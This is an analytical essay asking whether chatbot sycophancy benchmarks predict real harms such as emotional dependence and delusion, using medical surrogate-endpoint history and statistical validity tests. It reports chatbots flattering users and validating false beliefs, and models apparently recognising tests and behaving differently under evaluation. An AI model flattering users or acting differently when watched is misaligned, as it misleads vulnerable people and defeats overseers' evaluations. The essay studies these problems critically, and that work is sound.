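# Do Lower Sycophancy Scores Mean Less Harm? Chatbot Benchmarks as Surrogate Endpoints for Dependence and Delusion

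## Sycophancy scores, dependence harms and the idea of a surrogate endpoint

Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or their interests warrant. AI companies and outside researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are sets of test conversations that yield a score, and companies cite improving scores as part of the evidence that a new model is safer than the last. Much of the worry about sycophancy is that, over time, users will become attached to a chatbot at the expense of the rest of their lives, or develop delusional beliefs through long conversations with one. Whether a lower score means fewer such users is an empirical question, and medical researchers have studied the same kind of question for decades.

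The simplest cases of sycophancy concern facts. A user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the chatbot says it isn't, the user insists, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. Social sycophancy is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image, and it can occur without a factual error. For example, a user writes that he has stopped taking his sister's calls because she forgot his birthday and asks whether he is being fair, and the chatbot replies that he is setting a healthy boundary. There is no reference answer to check this reply against, so a tester has to judge how much sympathy would have been reasonable, which is usually a matter of degree. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) argues that pass/fail marks hide a spectrum of deference, and therefore grades 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models on five-point scales.

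Both kinds of sycophancy come partly from how companies train chatbots. People compare pairs of replies or press a thumbs-up button, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people approved. People mostly approve of correct and useful replies, but they also like to hear that they are right, and a person with a false belief will sometimes mark down the reply that corrects it. The man with the sister has even less reason to reward an unwelcome answer, since he cannot check it. Training on approval therefore rewards agreement to some extent. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave a similar account of an update to its GPT-4o model that it withdrew in spring 2025 for being too flattering. In statements that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reproduces, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it listed emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns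 that such behaviour can raise.

### Dependence harms

The term "dependence harms" covers two outcomes in real users. One is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Attachment that harms none of these doesn't count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly distinguishes healthy engagement from emotional reliance. Hours of use are a poor guide to this harm. A programmer may keep a chatbot open all day without harm, while someone who talks to one for forty minutes each night may have stopped seeing friends because the chatbot is easier company.

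The other outcome is a delusional belief that a person forms or strengthens in conversation with a chatbot. A delusion is a false belief held so firmly that contrary evidence does not change it, so a user who picks up a wrong idea about tax law or asks about astrology every morning has not suffered this harm. OpenAI's classification ranges from isolated delusions to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) and mania (abnormally high mood and energy, sometimes with delusions).

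Mental illness was common long before chatbots, as Platformer noted when OpenAI published its first figures, and the open question is how far chatbots trigger or worsen it. To estimate the harm from a count of deluded users, one would therefore also need to know how those people would have fared without the chatbot. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists reports of emotional dependence and delusional thinking from press coverage, public reporting and academic research. The reports are good reason to take the harms seriously, but they give no rate, and they can't be used to separate the effect of flattery from that of everything else a chatbot does.

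### Surrogate and true endpoints

High blood pressure damages the arteries that supply the brain, and people who have it suffer more strokes. Suppose a company is testing a new pill to lower it. Blood pressure takes a minute to measure, and a trial with a few hundred patients can show within weeks whether the pill works on it. Few patients have a stroke in any given year, so a trial that counts strokes needs thousands of people and several years. The company would therefore like to use blood pressure as a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that takes the place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker, cheaper or more common. The stroke is the *true endpoint*, the outcome that matters in itself.

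A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the true endpoint. A pill might lower blood pressure but also make clots more likely, so patients who took it would have better readings and perhaps more strokes. Its maker needs to know whether the pill's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes. A correlation between blood pressure and stroke in untreated people doesn't show this, and some drugs have improved a surrogate while harming the patients who took them.

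In the chatbot case, the new version of the model corresponds to the pill, the sycophancy score to the blood pressure reading, and a dependence harm in a real user to the stroke. The analogy is imperfect, and the chatbot case harder, because blood pressure is measured in the patient, while a sycophancy score is measured in the chatbot and can be obtained before anyone has used the new model. That makes the score more like a laboratory assay of the pill. A closer counterpart to blood pressure would be an early change in the user, such as greater certainty of being in the right or a stronger wish to come back.

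### The chain from score to harm

Inferring harm from a benchmark score therefore means linking the score to the chatbot's behaviour in deployment, that behaviour to a change in the user, and that change to the harm.

Evidence for the score would have to show that the test measures sycophancy, and does so consistently enough that a difference between two models' scores reflects a real difference in sycophancy.

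Validating a sycophancy benchmark as a surrogate for behaviour in deployment would require showing that models with lower scores also flatter less in real conversations, including long ones with vulnerable people. One reason they may not is that testers often reach a model through its programming interface, whereas the public uses an app in which the company has added standing instructions, known as a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports appropriate behaviour in 60% of simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm through the bare interface (margin of error 14 points), and in 94% with the system prompt of its consumer app (7 points). Those are not sycophancy tests, but nothing suggests that sycophancy is unaffected by the system prompt. The research organisation Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind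 for its 2026 mental health evaluation, partly to study this gap between interface and app.

Another reason is that models can often tell a test from real use. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states appear largely to distinguish the two, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysts found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness moves the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

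A change in the user is often called a proximal outcome, and evidence for it would have to come from people. Those who talk with the less flattering chatbot would have to end up, for example, less sure of a bad decision or less inclined to return to the chatbot instead of a friend. Comparing people who chose different chatbots would not be enough, because they may have differed beforehand.

Preventing those early changes would reduce cases of attachment or delusion only if the changes led to them often enough. A person can leave one conversation overconfident and be well a month later. The people most at risk may also respond differently from the volunteers in an ordinary experiment.

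Each link in the chain needs its own evidence. Suppose a company proved that an update had halved flattery in real conversations. Users might still become attached at the same rate, because the chatbot is patient, available at any hour and able to remember earlier conversations. Conversely, an experiment in which flattery makes people more certain does not show that any benchmark identifies the models that have this effect. Uncertainty also compounds across the links. If each of the four has an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 41% chance.

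### How laboratories use the scores

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the baseline safety tests for its future models, alongside its existing tests for suicide and self-harm. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the method. A system card is a company's published report on a model's safety tests. The model receives difficult conversations, such as ones in which the user shows signs of mania, and a second language model, an "LLM judge", checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies. The score is the share of replies that comply with the policies. On emotional reliance, it rose from about 0.51 to 0.98 between the August and October versions of GPT-5.

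Although neither test is named for sycophancy, both overlap with it, because OpenAI's guidelines tell the model to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, which is where agreement is most dangerous. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it carefully warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic, meaning real conversations with users. It is less careful about harm. The last step in its published process is to "validate that the mitigations improved safety", but every improvement it then reports is a fall in undesired replies, and it gives no figure for whether fewer users became attached or deluded. Press coverage can make the link between scores and safety seem even more direct. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports higher internal scores on self-harm,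 emotional reliance and mental health under a headline about safeguards.

OpenAI's practice in 2026 is similar, with more caveats. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all six of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance, and its overview calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". It adds that the results for teenagers are not estimates of how often the behaviours occur in typical use. It also cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, since policies, graders and datasets change. This makes it hard to infer a trend from several years of cards.

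Anthropic's post on protecting users' wellbeing treats sycophancy as one of two main topics, beside conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its system cards instead treat sycophancy as part of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The summary for Sonnet 5 lists it with hallucination as "markedly improved". The mental health chapter of the Fable 5.1 card has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating, but none on delusion or attachment. The disordered eating section includes one remark about dependence, which is that the model had become less likely to promise unconditional availability or to present itself as a confidant. Anthropic counts this as an improvement partly because it "may encourage users to consider other sources of support". By writing "may", Anthropic acknowledges that a change in the model's behaviour might not change what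 users do. Many of Anthropic's alignment scores come from an audit in which one model probes another over roughly 4,100 sessions and a judge model grades the transcripts. Anthropic says these scores are valuable mainly for comparing models.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2026) defines by capabilities that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically, with severe harm as a possible result. A test of that kind measures how well a model can manipulate people when someone wants it to, whereas sycophancy occurs without anyone asking for it. A model could therefore be poor at manipulating people on request and still agree with every deluded user.

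### Why use a surrogate at all

There is a strong case for relying on scores like these. The harms are rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, and it warned that small differences in measurement can change such numbers substantially. It compared the problem to screening for an uncommon disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a test that is right 99% of the time raises about a hundred false alarms for every true case. Much of the harm also happens where the company can't see it, such as when friendships lapse over months. Companies also replace their models quickly. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. By the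 time a study had followed users for a year, the company would have replaced the model several times. A company can run a benchmark before anyone is exposed to the model, and if it ignored the result, it would be releasing the model with less information.

A sycophancy score can improve while harm stays the same or increases. Sonnet 5 improved on sycophancy but got slightly worse on what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A lonely user who gets such a reply might ring a friend or move to a companion app that flatters him more, and the benchmark would record the same improvement in either case. OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach its models how to respond and to track how well they do, so a rising score shows at least that the model has learned the guide. Finding out whether the guide describes what protects people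 requires observing users. Georgetown Law's 2025 list of questions for AI companies includes whether they have compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of their chatbots in live tests, and how they have assessed the effects on people's behaviour, decisions and wellbeing.

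## Medical trials in which a surrogate endpoint misled, and some in which it held

More than once, doctors have given a drug to large numbers of patients because it improved a surrogate, and later trials that counted deaths or fractures showed that the drug had no benefit or caused harm. Other surrogates have predicted patient outcomes so consistently that regulators now approve drugs based on them alone. The best-known failures drew attention because they were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how often surrogates fail.

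### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These survivors are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) estimate in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that doctors were therefore giving the drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, although nobody had shown that the drugs saved lives.

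The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice in patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators first gave the patients encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats went away. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, in which they received either the drug or a placebo. Everyone who took a drug in the main trial had therefore already improved on the surrogate endpoint.

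The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) found that, after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.6 to 4.5). The relative increase was even larger for the outcome the drugs were meant to prevent. On the drugs, 33 patients died of an irregular heart rhythm or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo, which made the risk 3.6 times as high.

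The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). One year after entering the trial, 90% of the treated patients and 95% of those on placebo were alive (American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 2010). DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write that the drugs "tripled the death rate", which somewhat overstates the result for deaths from all causes.

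Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor watching for milder side effects would have had no warning. Moricizine stayed in the study a little longer, but a second trial of it also ended early, after an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol or less LDL cholesterol in their blood have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raises HDL and lowers LDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between the particles that carry it. Patient Care reported that a few days before the main trial ended in December 2006, a Pfizer executive told investors that the company was getting ready to apply for approval.

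Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, randomised 15,067 patients to atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, both surrogates had improved substantially in the torcetrapib group, with HDL 72.1% above its starting level and LDL 24.9% below.

Patients on torcetrapib did worse. The investigators had planned to follow patients for four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days, on the advice of the safety monitoring board. By then 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib had died of heart disease or had a heart attack, stroke or hospital stay for unstable angina, compared with 5.0% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in two groups over time, was 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44). For death from any cause it was 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19). The American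 College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports 49 deaths from cardiovascular causes among patients on torcetrapib and 35 among the others, and 40 and 20 deaths from other causes.

Patients on torcetrapib had more aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt, and their potassium fell. Their systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) rose by 5.4 mm Hg, compared with 0.9 in the other group. *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* attributes the hormonal change to an action specific to this drug. The rise in blood pressure explains the deaths poorly. Among patients whose pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg, 0.9% died, compared with 1.5% of those with a smaller rise or none. That comparison wasn't planned in advance, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Barter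 and colleagues called the mechanism unknown and couldn't rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

A later trial tested a similar drug, evacetrapib, which also improved patients' cholesterol. After a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8% of those on placebo had had a cardiovascular event, a hazard ratio of 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11), according to *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*. This makes it less likely that every drug in the class is dangerous, so something particular to torcetrapib probably caused the harm. It also weakens the case for cholesterol as a surrogate, because evacetrapib greatly improved cholesterol readings and had no apparent harm, yet didn't reduce cardiovascular events.

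### Sodium fluoride and bone density

Sodium fluoride makes the spine denser, which ought to prevent fractures in people with osteoporosis, whose bones are thin and break easily. Doctors had used it against osteoporosis for more than 30 years when Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of medical treatments, assessed it. Kleerekoper noted that the early studies suggesting it reduced vertebral fractures had no control group.

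In 1990 Riggs and colleagues published a four-year trial in 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who had already fractured a vertebra. They randomly assigned the women to 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo, and gave all of them calcium. In the fluoride group, median bone density rose by 35% in the lower spine, where the inside of each vertebra is mostly spongy bone, and by 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. It fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer (cortical) bone.

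The women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures and those on placebo had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. The lecture slides by DeMets, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, mark this difference as statistically significant, but the trial report does not. Fractures elsewhere in the body were three times as common on fluoride, 72 compared with 24. One woman could account for several of these fractures, vertebral or otherwise. Side effects required a lower dose in 54 women on fluoride and 24 on placebo, and a third of all participants did not complete the trial.

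The study was small, and people disputed it at the time. *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis*, the published correspondence from Kanis, Mallette and colleagues, opens with the objection that the trial's design may have magnified the risks and hidden some of the benefits. A later meta-analysis partly supports the critics. In *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) found that non-vertebral fractures became more common as the dose rose, so a trial at a lower dose might have shown less harm. But they found no reduction at any dose in vertebral fractures, which a denser spine should have prevented.

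### Blood sugar in the ACCORD trial

In type 2 diabetes, the usual surrogate is glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Before 2008, the case for it was stronger than for any of the other surrogates that failed. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes [ACCORD] Study Group, 2008) cited studies in which each additional percentage point of glycated haemoglobin was associated with 18% more cardiovascular events, 12 to 14% more deaths and 37% more eye or kidney disease, after adjustment for other risk factors. Some guidelines already recommended lowering selected patients' levels to near normal.

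The ACCORD trial randomised 10,251 patients with a median glycated haemoglobin level of 8.1%, all of whom had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it. One group aimed for a level below 6.0% and the other for 7.0 to 7.9%. Doctors could use any drugs on the market to reach these targets. Within a year, the groups' median levels had settled at 6.4% and 7.5%. If the observational figures had described the effect of treatment, that difference should have reduced deaths by about an eighth.

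In the intensive group 257 patients died, compared with 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46). The investigators stopped intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years, by which time it had led to about one extra death for every 95 patients. The main outcome, a combination of cardiovascular death and non-fatal heart attacks and strokes, looked slightly better under intensive treatment (352 patients compared with 371, hazard ratio 0.90, 0.78 to 1.04). Lower glycated haemoglobin correctly predicted fewer non-fatal heart attacks (hazard ratio 0.76), but cardiovascular deaths in the same patients rose instead of falling (hazard ratio 1.35).

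The cause of the extra deaths is still unknown. The investigators judged that dangerously low blood sugar had probably played a part in only one death in each group, and NEJM Journal Watch likewise says that it accounts for few of the deaths, although episodes that needed medical help were more common under intensive treatment (3.1% a year) than under standard treatment (1.0%). Other possible explanations are that patients in the intensive group took more drugs, changed them more often, gained more weight and had a faster fall in blood sugar. The trial could not separate these explanations because it compared two whole treatment strategies.

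The excess of deaths seen in the first report also faded with longer follow-up. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* covers a median of 8.8 years, over which the groups no longer differed clearly in deaths from any cause. Cardiovascular deaths were still more common among those who had received intensive treatment, with a hazard ratio of 1.20. The benefit predicted from the surrogate did not appear in the later results either.

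### HIV viral load

Viral load is the amount of HIV's genetic material in a patient's blood. The virus destroys the immune cells that protect against other infections, so researchers had a strong biological reason to expect that lowering viral load would reduce AIDS. Before 1997, drug companies in the United States could use viral load to win provisional approval, but full approval required trials that counted AIDS-related illnesses and deaths.

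Those trials made it possible to check the surrogate. In 1996 a group of scientists from industry, universities and government brought together data on more than 5,000 patients. *Collaborative Analyses*, a set of slides by Murray, a former reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), goes through the results. In one company's trials, the risk of disease progression in patients whose viral load stayed down for 114 to 141 days was about a quarter of that in patients who never responded. This is suggestive at best, since people who respond to a drug may have been healthier to begin with.

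Comparing randomised groups avoids this problem, and Murray reports such a comparison for 13 trials that measured both viral load and illness. Eleven found a clinical benefit, one of them only in a subset of patients. The other two, of delavirdine and nevirapine, found no significant benefit. More importantly, every group whose viral load fell by at least 0.3 to 0.5 log10 relative to the control group (a cut of a half to two-thirds) also had a clinical benefit.

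In a separate pooled analysis of 16 randomised trials, each tenfold fall in viral load after 24 weeks was associated with a 51% lower rate of AIDS or death (41 to 59%). But two comparisons between drugs could show similar changes in viral load and different effects on patients, so short-term changes were still an imperfect surrogate.

The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) reports that the association held across stages of illness, treatment histories and drug combinations, and that in July 1997 an advisory committee agreed that viral load could support full approval, with conditions. Companies would have to show that the virus stayed suppressed for at least 48 weeks, and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, should change in a consistent direction.

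CD4 counts show that two markers of the same disease can differ in reliability. In a trial of 467 patients that DeMets describes in his slides, CD4 counts at two months favoured the drug didanosine over zalcitabine. Yet 100 patients on didanosine died, compared with 88 on zalcitabine, a difference that came close to statistical significance.

A later trial, SMART, examined what happened when the virus was allowed to return. It compared 5,472 patients who either stayed on treatment continuously or stopped whenever their CD4 count was above 350 and restarted when it fell below 250. Murray's slides, hosted by the Forum for Collaborative Research (2010), give the risk of disease progression or death as 2.5 times as high in the group that took breaks, and the risk of death alone as 1.9 times as high. Serious heart, kidney and liver complications were also 1.5 times as common in that group, although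 its members took fewer drugs. These results strongly support viral suppression as a surrogate, because we would not expect them if suppression merely accompanied good health. Murray wrote that no other surrogate in drug development had been confirmed as rigorously.

### Blood pressure

Large cohort studies linked high blood pressure to strokes and heart attacks. That evidence alone would make blood pressure no better a surrogate than glycated haemoglobin, but randomised trials then found fewer strokes and heart attacks in patients whose blood pressure was lowered by drugs. The reduction in strokes was close to that expected from the cohort studies. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* reports that researchers consider blood pressure the closest thing to a "gold standard" surrogate.

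An unusual amount of evidence supports blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* quotes a passage that justifies its use by citing a meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants. The more a treatment lowered systolic pressure in those trials, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and major cardiovascular events. Deaths from any cause followed the same pattern, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

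The benefits for particular diseases also differed between drug classes. Calcium channel blockers, which relax artery walls, tend to protect somewhat better against stroke than other classes but somewhat worse against heart failure. Diuretics, which make the kidneys excrete salt and water, do well against heart failure. Two drugs can therefore lower blood pressure equally but leave patients with different risks, because each has other effects on the body.

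Trust in blood pressure as a surrogate is therefore justified mainly for the kinds of drug that the trials covered. DeMets and colleagues accept it as a validated surrogate in trials of drugs for high blood pressure, but they warn that a surrogate's validity may not carry over to another class, or even to another drug in the same class, especially when a drug has important unintended effects. Even if a drug with an untried mechanism lowers blood pressure exactly as much as a new diuretic, it has much less evidence behind it, because other diuretics have been tested in trials for decades.

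### Why a surrogate fails

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets diagrammed the ways a surrogate can fail. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprinted their diagrams. In the simplest one, the surrogate is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome, so a treatment that changes only the surrogate does nothing for the patient. For example, smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, but cleaning the fingers does not prevent cancer.

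A disease can also harm patients through several paths, only one of which includes the surrogate. If a treatment blocks only that path, patients may benefit, but by less than we would expect from the change in the surrogate.

Or the treatment may have effects outside the disease process, like the clots in the earlier example of a blood pressure pill, that cancel or outweigh the benefit. Of these explanations, only this one readily accounts for patients getting worse while the surrogate improves (statisticians call some results of this kind a surrogate paradox). A treatment that changes only an irrelevant marker would at worst bring no benefit.

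Fleming and DeMets also described the opposite error, in which a treatment helps patients by a route the surrogate misses. Something like this happened in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which followed 1,441 patients for an average of six years. DeMets recounts that tiny deformities in the blood vessels of the retina at first seemed to get worse under tight control of blood sugar. Over the longer term, tight control clearly reduced visual impairment and the need for laser surgery. Researchers who had relied on the early measurement might have abandoned a useful treatment.

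CAST is one of the cases in which the treatment affected patients by a route other than the surrogate. If the extra beats had only been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have been useless, but it would not have more than doubled the death rate. Animal experiments suggest that drugs of this type provoke dangerous rhythms when part of the heart is short of blood, which could plausibly explain the deaths. The trial's investigators regarded the mechanism as unknown.

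Torcetrapib belongs in the same group because it affected aldosterone and blood pressure, and because evacetrapib did not share its harms. But removing those harms would not have made it a good drug. The evacetrapib result suggests that raising HDL with these drugs does not prevent heart attacks, so HDL was probably a poor surrogate even apart from torcetrapib's side effects.

ACCORD most likely belongs in this group too, although the evidence is weaker. Lower blood sugar seems to have brought part of the benefit doctors expected, since there were fewer non-fatal heart attacks, but some other feature of intensive treatment caused more deaths than this prevented.

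Fluoride best fits the diagram with several paths. Whether a bone breaks depends on its density, material quality and structure, and a density scan of the spine measures mainly density. The fit is imperfect because fluoride also seems to have made the new bone weaker and thinned the cortical bone of the forearm, so it probably did some harm of its own.

The same diagrams help explain why some surrogate endpoints held. HIV causes the disease, and the drugs help patients mostly by suppressing the virus, so measuring the virus captures most of their effect. Blood pressure drugs likewise provide much of their benefit by lowering blood pressure, and the remaining benefit differs between drug classes.

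### What separated the successes from the failures

Neither the strength of the original correlation nor a plausible mechanism separated the surrogates that held from those that misled. Glycated haemoglobin had a graded relationship with death that survived adjustment for other risk factors, and cohort studies supplied the same sort of evidence for blood pressure. Plausibly, denser bones should break less, and calming an irregular heart should prevent sudden death. Without outcome trials, people comparing these arguments would have had trouble predicting which surrogates would hold.

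For the surrogates that held, researchers had measured both the surrogate and patients' outcomes in many randomised trials. With 13 or 123 such trials, researchers can check whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also helped patients most. They can't do that with a single trial, however large. The torcetrapib trial, ILLUMINATE, had 15,067 patients and could show that the drug was harmful, but researchers needed the evacetrapib results to suggest how much of the problem lay with the drug and how much with the surrogate. Statisticians have developed formal criteria based on this kind of comparison across trials.

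The treatments in those trials also have to vary in how they work. In colon cancer, trials established that "death or cancer recurrence" could serve as a surrogate for one family of chemotherapy regimens. Checkpoint inhibitors, which release the immune system to attack cancer, work differently. DeMets and colleagues discuss an analysis of 24 trials of these drugs, in which the effect on tumour shrinkage had a correlation of only 0.57 with the effect on survival (uncertainty range 0.23 to 0.89). Patients whose tumours shrink do live longer, but a doctor can infer little from that about whether a drug that shrinks more tumours will keep more patients alive. The trials for viral load and blood pressure, by contrast, covered drugs with several mechanisms, so a peculiarity of one class could not account for the whole relationship.

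Another reason to measure outcomes early is that a surrogate becomes harder to test once doctors believe in it and act on it. Murray recalls that after 1996, HIV patients and their doctors were unwilling to continue an assigned treatment once the virus had rebounded, just to see whether illness followed. Effective drugs had also made illness so rare that trials would have needed enormous numbers of patients. The evidence for viral load existed because regulators had insisted on counting illnesses and deaths while it was still feasible. Doctors were already using the heart rhythm drugs widely before researchers counted the deaths.

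The equivalent for a sycophancy score would be to study a series of changes to chatbots, covering several kinds of change and several companies, and to measure both the score and the number of users who became harmfully attached or deluded each time.

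## Statistical tests of whether a surrogate is valid

The earliest formal tests of a surrogate need data from only one trial, while most later ones compare many trials. Single-trial tests are more practical for chatbots, since a research group could realistically run one trial but not twenty, but they are mostly not enough to show that a surrogate is valid.

In the formulas below, Z is the treatment (1 for people who receive it, 0 for the rest), S is the surrogate and T is the true endpoint. On average, the treatment changes S by *a* and T by *b*.

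### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Under his definition, a measure S is a surrogate for an outcome T if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. The definition covers only whether there is an effect, because Prentice thought a definition that linked the sizes of the two effects would be much harder to apply. Whether S qualifies depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice wrote that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol.

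To make the definition testable, Prentice required the outcome to be independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, people with the same value of the surrogate must have the same risk whether or not they received the treatment. If two patients have a systolic pressure of 130, one because of a pill and the other without it, they should be equally likely to have a stroke. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so P(T | S) must differ from P(T).

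Statisticians usually check four things. The treatment must affect S, it must affect T, S must be associated with T, and the treatment's effect on T must vanish after adjustment for S. The last check uses a regression, which estimates how T varies with Z and S together:

T = constant + *b′*Z + *g*S + error

Here *g* is the change in T associated with a one-unit change in S, and *b′* is the part of the treatment effect that remains after adjustment. Prentice's criterion requires *b′* to be zero. To test this, researchers need one randomised trial in which they measure both S and T in every participant. If T is a yes/no outcome, such as having a delusion, they can use logistic regression, which models the odds of the outcome. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* adapts the criteria in this way for infections.

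Few surrogates could pass such a strict test. Prentice considered "advanced breast cancer" as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that, among women with the diagnosis, screening made no further difference to survival.

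The test also has a statistical flaw. A surrogate can pass because the trial was too small to find a significant *b′*. It can also fail because the trial shows no clear treatment effect on S or T, and the last criterion is meaningless without both effects. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, applied the criteria to five sets of data, and in four of them the first three criteria already failed. One was a schizophrenia trial that compared the same daily dose of a drug taken once or twice a day. The schedule made no difference to patients, so the criteria could not be used, however good the surrogate was. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in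 practice.

### The proportion of the effect explained

In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed a measure of how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for:

PE = (*b* − *b′*) / *b*

If a pill prevents ten strokes per 1,000 patients, and adjusting for blood pressure reduces that effect to four, the proportion explained is 0.6. This measure uses the same data as Prentice's criteria.

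Despite its name, this quantity isn't a proportion, because it can fall below 0 or above 1. In the data sets that Molenberghs and colleagues examined, it was 1.34 for ovarian cancer, −0.94 for the schizophrenia trial, and 0.51 for colorectal cancer, with a 95% confidence interval for the last from −4.97 to 5.99. The intervals are wide because the formula divides by *b*, which is often close to zero.

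Larger trials would narrow the intervals but would not fix a more basic problem with the proportion explained. Molenberghs and colleagues showed that it combines the correlation between S and T in individual patients, the ratio of the two treatment effects, and the relative spread of S and T. The relative spread has nothing to do with whether the surrogate is good. If patients' surrogate values were twice as spread out, with the same treatment effects and the same correlation with the outcome, the proportion explained would halve.

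### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate (S) that is strongly and positively associated with a good outcome (T), but makes the outcome worse, as the heart rhythm drugs in CAST did. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way this can happen. Suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail, higher values of both S and T are better, and robustness adds 10 points to each. The treatment adds 1 point to S and subtracts 1 point from T.

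| Patients | Treated | Average S | Average T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | No | 0 | 0 |
| Frail | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Robust | No | 10 | 10 |
| Robust | Yes | 11 | 9 |

If patients also vary randomly around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between S and T is 0.94. Robust patients do far better than frail ones on both measures, and this difference is much larger than the effect of the treatment. Yet the treatment harms both kinds of patient. A larger bonus for robustness would bring the correlation even closer to 1.

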